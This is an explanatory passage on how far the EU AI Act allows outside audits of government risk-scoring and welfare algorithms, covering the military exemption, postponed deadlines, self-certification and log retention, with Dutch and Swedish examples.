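The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it gives nobody a right to audit a targeting system or a security service's watchlist. Police and welfare software has no such blanket exemption, and the Act would also cover a military system that a police force adopted for ordinary policing. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to review whether new weapons are lawful, but not to publish the review or an error rate.

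The Act's main duties for civilian systems do not apply yet. The Act lists high-risk uses, including many in benefits, policing and the courts. Amendments passed in 2026 postponed the rules for these uses to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The first, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

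Systems already in use may have longer to comply. The Dutch inspectorate, writing before the amendments, expected the Act to apply to OXREC from 2030. Lawyers may also dispute whether the Act covers OXREC at all, since it is a fairly simple statistical formula. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OXREC to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins.

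When the rules take effect, public bodies will have to assess a high-risk system's risks to people's rights before using it. Regulators will be able to demand documentation, training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. But most developers of the listed systems will certify their own compliance, so the Act does not guarantee an outside audit. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) warns that government bodies, which assess their own systems, have an incentive to classify them as minimal risk.

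Deployers will also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. That is far too short for many checks an auditor might want to make. Lillian Scott, for example, was still waiting for a ruling nine years after Michigan accused her in 2014.

Until then, auditors of civilian systems in Europe rely mostly on data protection law, freedom of information and the powers of national audit offices. The EU's data protection regulation already requires a written assessment of the privacy risks of high-risk profiling, but the Dutch inspectorate found that the probation service had not made one for any of the four risk tools the inspectorate examined. The coming rules may already be having some effect. The Swedish agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using its model in order to assess whether it complied with the AI Act.
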